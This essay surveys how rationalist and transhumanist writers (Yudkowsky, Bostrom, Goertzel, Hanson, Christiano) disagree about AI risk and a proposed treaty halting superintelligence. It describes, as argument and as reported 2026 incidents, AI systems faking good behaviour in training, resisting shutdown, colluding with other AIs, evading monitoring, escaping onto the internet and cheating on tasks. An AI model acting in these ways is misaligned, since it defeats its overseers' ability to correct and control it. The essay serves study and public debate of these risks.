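# How Rationalist and Transhumanist Writers Disagree About AI Risk

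## How the two communities arose and what they share

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human minds. The rationalist community is the people and institutions that grew up around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, two blogs about how to reason better. Writers from both groups were arguing about superintelligent AI long before most universities or companies paid it much attention. They were largely the same people, and they read the same mailing lists and worked at the same few institutes. They have never agreed on whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone, free everyone from death, or rightly take humanity's place.

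The debate uses several specialised terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and a superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers describe it by its speed and by how many actors share in it. Alignment means making an AI pursue the aims that its makers, or humanity, intend, though the makers' aims and humanity's may differ. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Transhumanists think that potential is very large, so they might also count a comfortable world in which nobody ever escaped ageing as a catastrophe.

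### The Extropians

The organised transhumanist movement began in California. Max More, an immigrant from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, as Bostrom recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The institute brought together small, mostly separate groups of enthusiasts for life extension, space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). It did this mainly through its email list, where many people first encountered transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s.

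The Extropians' beliefs are easy to establish because they wrote them down repeatedly. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) rejected the inevitability of ageing and death, called humanity a transitory stage in the evolution of intelligence, and looked forward to life spreading through the cosmos. The politics leaned libertarian, with support for free speech and decentralised power and opposition to central control by self-proclaimed experts. He favoured "careful and cautious development" of technology but would not "stifle evolutionary advancement", a position that either side of the later dispute over AI could have cited.

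Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had joined the Extropians list in the 1990s, wanted something more respectable. In early 1998, he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to all political views. In *Announcement*, a message to the list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the association aimed to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline.

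The same list hosted one of the first organised arguments about superintelligence. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about it were too unfocused, so he invited 34 people to criticise the idea in writing, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of discussion open to anyone followed on the Extropians list.

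The invitation list included several people who would be prominent over the next quarter-century: More; Bostrom; Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student; Eric Drexler, who had written the first book on molecular nanotechnology; the roboticist Hans Moravec; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen during the discussion. According to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, Moravec had argued in 1988 that people should think of intelligent machines as their "mind children".

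The exchange settled little. Hanson complained on the list that many people expected enormous, rapid change, while few agreed on what it would be or why to expect it. But Vinge's replies already distinguished a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one. Yudkowsky, who thought More had underestimated how unlike humans an AI would be, began drafting a long document on how to build one.

### An institute to build AI, and an institute at Oxford

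Yudkowsky created the SL4 mailing list for people who were no longer startled by such ideas, and its first message went out in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", which the LessWrong post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* describes as the level at which the shocking thing is superhuman intelligence. In July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

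The institute originally set out to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes. By 2010 its purpose was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and otherwise improve humanity's odds of surviving its own technology. Between those dates, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

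Ben Goertzel's dealings with Yudkowsky show how closely the two camps were connected. In 2000, Yudkowsky visited Webmind, the New York company where Goertzel was trying to build AGI. Goertzel recalls in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky came to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him a new programming language, Flare, which the Singularity Institute later adopted as a tool for creating its own superhuman AI.

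The Singularity Institute is now best known for wanting nobody to build AGI, but its director of research from 2007 to 2010, Goertzel, was building it. In 2008 the institute helped pay for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, and eleven interns worked on it that summer. Goertzel's company Novamente gave the project its code. Goertzel stepped down after the institute lost interest in OpenCog. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel wrote warmly of the Singularity Institute and its conferences but disputed its "Scary Idea" that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AGI would very probably end the human race.

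The institute's public activities also mixed the two communities. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, then ran its own conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. The investor Peter Thiel, another participant in the early mailing-list discussions, became an important donor to the institute.

Bostrom meanwhile had a place to work on the same questions at Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 with a small part of a very large gift from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. One of Bostrom's earliest hires was Sandberg, a fellow Extropian, and the two lodged together in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, as Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

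The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford spent its early years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union would fund that work, according to Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report written as the institute closed. By about 2010 its researchers had concluded that enhancement would probably matter little in the coming years compared with global catastrophes and AI. Bostrom was then writing a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman praised. Drexler joined the institute's senior staff, and its visitors included Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ether. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024 after years of friction between the institute and the philosophy faculty.

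### From mailing list to rationalist community

LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* explains why Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a safe AI, spent years blogging about cognitive bias. He found the people on SL4 exasperating to argue with, tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence), and withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went too slowly, he decided to teach the reasoning skills first and find researchers among the people who learned them.

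The teaching began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. Sandberg counts it among the Oxford institute's outreach projects, and Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom among the blog's early contributors. Hanson and Yudkowsky used it in late 2008 to argue about how fast takeoff would be. In February 2009 LessWrong started as a separate community site, seeded with Yudkowsky's posts, known as the Sequences, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. Some of the first LessWrong users came from SL4. The Singularity Institute recruited from LessWrong, where many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute.

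Nobody involved seems to have set out to found a named movement. In a conversation recorded by Davis (2025), Michael Vassar, who became the institute's president in 2009, says that people at the 2008 summit did not yet speak of a "rationalist community". Around 2013, many of LessWrong's core members stopped posting there, some leaving for their own blogs and others for organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. This scattered group came to be called the "rationalist movement".

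Ray Kurzweil was a far more famous prophet of the singularity than Yudkowsky in those years, but he left no comparable community. Davis, a longtime LessWrong writer, thinks the philosophy made the difference, because engineers recognised talk of evidence and probability as their own language, whereas immortality and nanotechnology sounded to them like religion. Vassar guesses, less charitably, that demand for apocalyptic warnings rose faster than anyone's record of correct predictions, and that Kurzweil had the better record. Both men are insiders offering hunches, and both explanations could easily be true.

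### What nearly all of them assumed

The best short statement of the common ground is in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, opened this written debate with Goertzel in January 2012 by listing views they seemed to share. The list said that involuntary death is bad and the right technology can prevent it, that humans can enhance themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course and is unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. It also said that AGI will probably arrive this century and will transform the world completely, whether takeoff is slow or hard. According to the list, AGI could be an existential catastrophe or the best thing that ever happens to us, and a good result will take careful effort.

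That list rests on the belief that a computer can run a mind. Uploading is the clearest case. Bostrom describes it in three steps: scanning a particular brain in enough detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and emulating the whole structure on a powerful computer. The resulting software, which Hanson calls an "em", would have the original person's memories and personality. Transhumanists have always disagreed about whether it would be conscious or would be the same person. They also disagreed about the singularity, which some expected, while others doubted that AI would bring sudden change. They shared only the premise that machines could match and then exceed human thought.

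The last shared assumption is that the future could be vast. Max More expected life to fill the universe, and Bostrom later argued that the future could hold so much happiness that any delay in reaching it wastes an astronomical amount.

A person can accept everything on Muehlhauser's list and still be unsure whether to speed AI up or stop it, because the premises support both. If superintelligence could end involuntary death, then more people die for every year it is delayed. But if the future could be vast, then extinction would be a greater loss than all those deaths together, and almost any delay that lowered the risk would be worthwhile.

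Goertzel's first reply skipped the points of agreement and discussed the limits of rational thought. Goertzel and Muehlhauser both used a definition of intelligence that separates goals from the ability to reach them. Under that definition, a brilliant machine might want only to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Yet Goertzel felt this goal was stupid and somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Muehlhauser was defending the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. Someone who doubts this thesis has much less reason to fear an unaligned superintelligence.

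### Dropping the transhumanist label

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its summit to Singularity University, the school associated with Kurzweil, and agreed as part of the deal to change its name. The institute's announcement (MIRI, 2013) gives other reasons for choosing a blander name. Market research had found that researchers might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", the staff were turning to more technical work, and a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the teaching of reasoning. One reader in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* was glad that newcomers would no longer come to the institute through "weird initial associations".

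The institute's work changed along with its name. In *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2013) reported on a week-long workshop where four people, including Yudkowsky and the young theorist Paul Christiano, worked on how a system can reason about its own reasoning without paradox. That April, Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Nate Soares, who succeeded him in 2015, continued this approach.

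Timelines treats 2013 as the year when AI safety began to separate from transhumanism. That seems right for the change of label, but it is a poor date for a change of belief, because MIRI said that its mission remained the same and a contract had forced the renaming. At Oxford the shift had started about three years earlier, because of research priorities. The larger change came when new organisations such as OpenAI and new funders such as Open Philanthropy entered the field, and AI safety stopped depending on the old mailing-list circle. Not all critics accepted the separation. When the Oxford institute closed in 2024, the Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* still put transhumanism at the centre of the institute's work.

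### The main positions

The people who hold the views in the table below had earlier shared mailing lists, employers and, in one case, a landlord. "Successionists" are people who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Bostrom has no row because nearly every camp borrows from his arguments.

| Position | Main holders | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence must not be built | Yudkowsky, Soares | A worldwide halt, with governments enforcing it |
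| The danger is serious but the outcome is uncertain | Christiano and others | Alignment research, with more caution as the evidence of danger grows |
| AI will arrive through ordinary competition, and AIs are our descendants | Hanson | Rely mainly on markets and law, and deal with problems as they appear |
| AGI should be built | Goertzel, More | Goertzel: build it openly, under decentralised control. More: weigh the cost of restricting a technology as carefully as the cost of allowing it |
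| AI successors are acceptable or welcome | Moravec, later successionists | Let intelligent machines inherit the future |
| Defence and dispersed power can make AI safer | Buterin, Sandberg, Drexler | Speed up protective technologies and keep any single AI or owner from taking control |

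## Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence must not be built

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of a ban on superintelligence, at first wanted it built as soon as possible. He then spent about twenty years trying to work out how to make it safe. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, joined him late in that period and co-wrote the book that argues for the ban.

### Three changes of mind

In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which he wrote as a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come quickly because he thought it would end death and suffering. He argued that there was no need to worry about what a superintelligent machine would value. If life has a real meaning, he reasoned, something much smarter than a human would find it and act on it, and if life has none, nobody loses anything.

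Yudkowsky told this story as a criticism of himself in a series of blog posts in 2008. He first had doubts around 2000, when he was running an institute and began to want a fallback in case a superintelligence did not discover the right morality on its own. He developed the fallback into *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length design for an AI that would treat its goals as an approximation of what its programmers meant and would accept corrections. Longterm Wiki dates the institute's turn towards risk to 2005, but Yudkowsky himself was designing safeguards four years earlier.

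The second, deeper change came in about 2002 and 2003. Until then he had pictured an AI as a sort of person who would notice that a terrible goal was terrible. He came to see it as a process that steers the world towards some outcome, and he could find no reason to expect that humans would like that outcome. On this view, the AI he had planned to write in the 1990s would probably have killed everyone, despite his good intentions. He decided that a proper theory had to come before any code, and for most of the next two decades the institute worked on pieces of that theory. MIRI (2025) says that its attempt to make superhuman AI safe to build lasted from 2000 to about 2022.

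AI arrived while the theory was still missing. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post began by declaring that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the later book. The date allowed readers to take the post as a joke, but almost everything Yudkowsky has written since suggests that he meant it.

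Yudkowsky moved from despair to campaigning in 2023 because the public was more receptive than he had expected. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and he wrote an op-ed for TIME magazine demanding an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. It was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI concluded that governments might act after all. In its communications strategy for 2024, MIRI said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere, and that nothing less would be enough.

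### The argument in six steps

Yudkowsky set out the technical case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons why AGI would kill everyone. He called the list poorly organised. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later version of the same list with a new opening. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the book's three parts as the basic case, a fictional story of how the disaster might happen, and a discussion of what to do.

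The book's title leaves out two conditions. In the sentence that The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes from the book, everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques *and* anything like the present understanding of AI. So the authors are not claiming that superintelligence must be fatal whoever builds it and whenever. Some of their steps are about logic and would hold in any century, while others are about how companies make AI now:

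1. Companies grow AI systems and do not design them. This is a claim about present methods.
2. Training selects behaviour and does not fix the goals behind it. This too is about present methods, though Yudkowsky suspects that something more general lies underneath.
3. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence. This is a claim about logic.
4. Most goals give an agent a reason to take resources and to protect itself. This is close to logic, given an agent that plans ahead and has a goal without a natural stopping point.
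5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. This is a forecast.
6. Nobody can repeat the first critical attempt. This follows by logic if the forecast is right.

### What training leaves open

A programmer writes ordinary software line by line and can usually say what each line is for. Engineers make a large neural network by writing a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs score well. They can print out every number afterwards, but they can't tell from the numbers what the system is aiming at.

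Yudkowsky does not expect better tools for inspecting an AI's thoughts to solve the problem. If researchers found that a medium-strength system was planning to kill them, they would know not to run it, but they still wouldn't know how to build a strong system that has no such plan, and a less careful company might run its own. They also couldn't safely use the tools as a training signal, because each adjustment that removes bad thoughts the tools can detect also favours bad thoughts they miss.

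The claim about goals rests on the observation that training scores what a system does, and many different goals could lead to the same well-scored behaviour. Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection in effect scored our ancestors only on inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on. Yet humans ended up wanting food, sex, status and company, and hardly anyone wants to maximise gene copies. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception. In a milder example from the book, which Kraus also discusses, humans evolved a taste for energy-rich food and ended up liking ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from the ancestral diet.

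The timing of the mismatch matters as much as the mismatch itself. For most of prehistory, what humans wanted roughly matched what served their genetic fitness, and the two diverged after a late burst of technology. If AI follows the same pattern, good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. How much can be inferred from this single case is one of the main disputes in the field, and a later section covers it.

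Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect the pattern to recur. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects it towards the single right answer. But a system with the wrong goal may do perfectly well on every test its makers set, so training doesn't correct the goal. He concludes that as systems grow more powerful, their abilities will carry over to new situations more reliably than their good behaviour will.

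The developers' scoring adds to the problem because human raters make predictable mistakes, and an AI that learned exactly what they reward would learn those mistakes too. A system clever enough to understand its situation could also behave well just to get through training. Developers have to train the system while it is too weak to kill anyone, then rely on that training once it is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky thinks most alignment proposals fail at this shift from safe conditions to dangerous ones.

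Critics often miss that Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think aligning a superintelligence is impossible. He thinks researchers could build an aligned one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work.

### Paperclips

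The argument here uses the orthogonality thesis, which Muehlhauser defended against Goertzel. According to this thesis, an agent that can work out how to achieve goals can do so for any goal. Working out how to cure malaria takes the same kind of thinking as working out how to cover Australia with garden gnomes, and being very good at that thinking does not give the agent a reason to prefer curing malaria.

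A related claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The standard example, which Bostrom published in 2003, is an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. People are made of atoms that could become paperclips, and they might switch the AI off or build a rival to it. So even without hating people, the AI has reasons to gather resources, improve itself and remove humans. Until it was sure of winning, it would also have every reason to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and from the outside it would look just like an AI that was.

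Yudkowsky has said that he meant the paperclip story to be about an AI whose training happens to leave it with a preference for some tiny, pointless molecular shape. Many people take it to be about a factory owner who gives a careless order. The obvious remedy for a careless order is better wording, but that wouldn't help in Yudkowsky's version, where nobody ordered paperclips and nobody knew how to put any particular goal into the machine.

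Orthogonality and instrumental convergence prove less by themselves than people sometimes suppose. Orthogonality is only the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. To argue that this is likely, Yudkowsky also needs the claim that training does not determine a machine's goals, so someone who thinks it does can accept orthogonality without being worried. Instrumental convergence depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wanted only to finish one crossword would have little use for a galaxy's worth of resources. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), MIRI's own introduction to the subject, lists as a separate premise that superintelligence will very likely behave in a goal-oriented way. That seems the more careful way to lay out the argument, because it shows readers which steps they could reject.

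MIRI worked for years on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, but could not find a consistent formula for an agent that would permit its own shutdown without also trying to bring it about. This is hard because almost any task gives an agent a reason to stay running, since an AI told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off. Yudkowsky compares training in an exception to teaching a system all of arithmetic except that 222 plus 222 makes 555. The exception might hold on the training examples, but he expects it to fail on new problems. The alternative he proposed in 2004 was to give the AI the values humanity would have on reflection, but he now thinks that is far too complicated for a first try.

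### Why there would be only one attempt

The forecast that a superintelligence would win begins with the claim that AI will not stop at human level. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the board game Go. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, surpassed all human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself. Bensinger and colleagues add that within a year Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. This is good evidence that human ability is not a limit for AI, but much weaker evidence about a contest for the world, because no AI can practise conquering the Earth the way a Go program practises, over millions of games with exact rules.

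Yudkowsky describes one way a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the results in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, the factory builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, and everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second. He calls this a lower bound, since a real superintelligence would presumably think of something better. He thinks humans would be like a medieval engineer who has the full plans of an air conditioner but can't say why cold air would come out of it.

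This makes the forecast hard to argue against. A chemist who showed that the microscopic machines could never work would refute only one illustration of the claim. The claim rests on a general judgement about how much power intelligence can give, and people with similar technical knowledge disagree widely about that.

Yudkowsky expects rival AIs to make deals with each other rather than keep each other in check, as some writers hope. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a machine, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the design for its human employers. The designer can offer the inspector half the universe in return for approving the design. The humans could not join this bargain because they cannot read the AIs' code well enough to trust a promise.

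If a superintelligence would defeat humanity in a conflict, people will survive only if the first system capable of killing everyone chooses not to. Engineers normally learn from failures, and Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from losing the chance to do so. He accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but he worries that some problems will not appear until a failure could kill everyone. His main example is an AI sincerely concluding that it could now defeat its makers.

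The events of 2026 fit both halves of that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet, and how agents were breaking into other companies' systems by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. Nobody had asked them to do this, and it looks a good deal like instrumental convergence in systems made by present methods. But people found out, shut the agents down and investigated, which is the ordinary cycle of failure and repair. Yudkowsky argues that this cycle will stop working at some higher level of ability, and incidents below that level can't show where it lies.

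### The pivotal act

For years Yudkowsky's answer was a "pivotal act," in which whoever first had an AGI would use it for one large task that would stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. The AGI would only have to do that task without killing everybody, not govern the world or understand all human values.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", meaning to destroy all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this and uses it to indicate how much power the job would take. The act has to be that drastic because other developers are close behind. By his estimate, two years after the leader can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. In his view, a careful company that builds only a harmless AI would not stop them.

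This left Yudkowsky with a problem of his own making. An AI strong enough to stop the other developers is also strong enough to kill everyone, so its makers would need to have already solved alignment, on the first attempt. He looked for an act that was weak enough to be safe but strong enough to matter, and concluded that none exists. The plan therefore depended on solving alignment in time, and it no longer made sense once MIRI gave up hope of doing so.

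The same reasoning rules out a more respectable proposal, a single international AGI project with all competitors banned. MIRI (2025) replied that by far the most likely result is that everyone dies. Removing the competition gives researchers more time, but it does not give them a way to align the AGI.

The remaining option was for nobody to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky had dismissed that idea in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so even if all the big developers held back, they would only delay it. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. The treaty that MIRI now promotes is meant to bring about that halt.

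### The treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes fifteen articles. Article I forbids signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. It takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its model.

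The 2025 draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetical operations they use, known as FLOP. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and places runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twenty times the ceiling. Developers could keep running models trained above the ceiling but could not train new ones.

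Inspectors can't observe FLOP directly, so they would monitor chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large clusters are hard to hide because they draw a lot of power. Under the draft, anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres) would have to keep them in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower threshold of eight top chips from 2024.

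The limits on research are more unusual, and many readers will find them harder to accept. A cap on computing power becomes less effective if algorithms improve, because each improvement lets a developer do more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make cheating easier, such as a method for training a large model across thousands of scattered home computers. Governments would in effect be policing what computer scientists may study and publish. This is far from the libertarian politics of the Extropians, on whose mailing list Yudkowsky first argued about these questions.

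*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, counts any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended. A company could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better coding assistant.

States that refuse to sign are the hardest problem. Members would keep their access to AI chips and outsiders might lose theirs, which gives governments a reason to join. Article I does not oblige members to impose the ban on outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) discussed responses ranging from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a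 rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. He means that states should act under a known rule and as a last resort, and he has rejected violence by individuals.

Whether an airstrike on a data centre is reasonable depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is. If the data centre belongs to a nuclear power, the strike could start a nuclear war, which would kill an enormous number of people but probably not everyone. Someone who is nearly certain that an AI built there will kill everyone should take that risk, but the decision is much harder for someone who puts the chance at one in ten. That person would also want to know how sure the intelligence services are about what is in the building.

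Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, but MIRI has tried to show that it could. In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, and argues that China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to take part in global AI governance. The statements count against the common claim that China would never talk, but they do not amount to an agreement to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

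### The campaign in 2026

MIRI now does most of its work in public. In *Announcing* (June 2026), it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and reported six new papers by its governance team. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was due to debate the policy writer Dean Ball at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence, but Ball's journey was delayed, so Bourgon took part in a fireside chat instead.

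By November the political setting had changed considerably. MIRI pointed to the year's rogue AI incidents and to calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. MIRI still asks for a halt rather than a slowdown. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a company that takes an extra year to build one only delays the same outcome by a year, unless somebody uses that time to secure a halt.

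The institute also began advertising that month with a video campaign, Do Not Accept, made with the agency Don't Panic. The LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone, so viewers learn only that extinction is bad. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. The complaint is fair, but the argument's six steps probably wouldn't fit in a cinema advertisement.

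### Making people cleverer first

Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain how the time gained by a halt should be used. They do not propose more alignment research of the present kind. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that the field had no way to recognise real progress if it occurred, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. If he is right, a hundred-year halt might produce many papers and no way to tell which were correct.

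Yudkowsky and Soares therefore favour enhancing human intelligence. They hope that much smarter people could tell an alignment plan that works from one that only sounds good, before everyone's survival depends on it. They also think enhancing people is safer than building a smarter machine, because an enhanced person starts out with human motives, which nobody knows how to give an AI. Yudkowsky said in TIME that he might exempt AI systems trained only on biology from the ban, provided they were nowhere near able to talk or plan.

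The candidate methods include gene therapy for adults, embryo selection, brain implants and uploading. Yudkowsky and Soares have worked out this plan in far less detail than the treaty. It is also slow. A child whose parents chose the embryo for intelligence would need more than twenty years to become a researcher, and no one has yet shown that any of the faster methods would raise an adult's intelligence by much. The treaty would have to hold for decades while governments controlled both chips and ideas. The premise about motives is also open to question, since a large enough change to a brain might alter what the person cares about.

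The plan would make little sense coming from someone who thinks people should stay as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares remain transhumanists and want superintelligence eventually. Scher and colleagues put "premature" in the title of their treaty for the same reason. Yudkowsky also describes the worst case in transhumanist terms, as a sphere of self-replicating probes spreading at nearly the speed of light from where the Earth used to be and turning every galaxy they can reach into something of no value. He counts those galaxies as part of the loss because he thinks humanity's descendants could have used them.

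## Christiano and others who share the fear but not the certainty

Many people who work on AI safety think a superintelligence could kill everyone but don't think it almost certainly will. Paul Christiano has given the fullest account of why they disagree with Yudkowsky. He was one of the four people at MIRI's 2013 workshop, and he later worked on alignment at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. Christiano (2022) replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

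### What Christiano accepts

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control away from humans. He considers this much more likely than humanity killing itself with a destructive physical technology. The takeover might look like an abrupt coup that people have little opportunity to resist. He doesn't expect a clear warning that everyone recognises, because companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment and nothing will force them to solve it in time. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge like this, and the response to COVID made him less confident.

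He also accepts much of the technical case. He thinks that above some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive would behave well in training to keep its influence over the world. He says many alignment projects avoid the hard parts because researchers drift towards problems they can solve. In 2022 he saw no plan that was likely to work without a lot of revision.

In a LessWrong post of April 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for one by the smarter systems those AIs build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points of that from takeover and the rest from causes such as war. His highest figure, 46%, was the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in any way within those ten years, including through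 a permanent dystopia. Someone quoting his "P(doom)", the usual name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, could therefore fairly pick anything from 11% to 46%. He warned that the figures were rough and that he gave different ones on different days.

### Learning before the critical attempt

Yudkowsky holds that humanity must align the first dangerous AI on the first try. Christiano agrees, but thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with a different claim, that researchers can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot by building small models of alignment failures, trying to meet still-unmet standards for understanding how networks work internally, and working on theoretical questions.

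Yudkowsky argues that a clever AI might behave well only to fool its programmers, which would hide its other faults until it was too late. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone may die, but if they succeed, they can see the other faults and work on them.

Christiano also doubts that an AI would hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. Developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and that training selects against any system that holds back. So before an AI can design molecular machines, people should have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This seems right for abilities that developers train and test, but it is less reassuring about abilities they never ask for, such as evading the developers' monitoring.

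The AI agents that got loose at OpenAI in May 2026 gave researchers a real failure to study before any critical attempt, much as Christiano expected. People still disagree about whether the lessons will apply to a much stronger system. Christiano sees no reason for developers to jump from weak systems to strong ones, since they can keep training as ability grows. But he does not think the learning will happen automatically. Nothing compels a company to solve alignment before it builds AGI, and he thinks this makes the institutional problem far harder but adds little to the scientific difficulty.

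Christiano gives little weight to MIRI's failures as evidence that alignment is hard. MIRI looked for a consistent formula for an AI that accepts correction and did not find one, but a small group would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He thinks people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, because society has barely tried to solve it.

### Whether AI can help, and who checks its work

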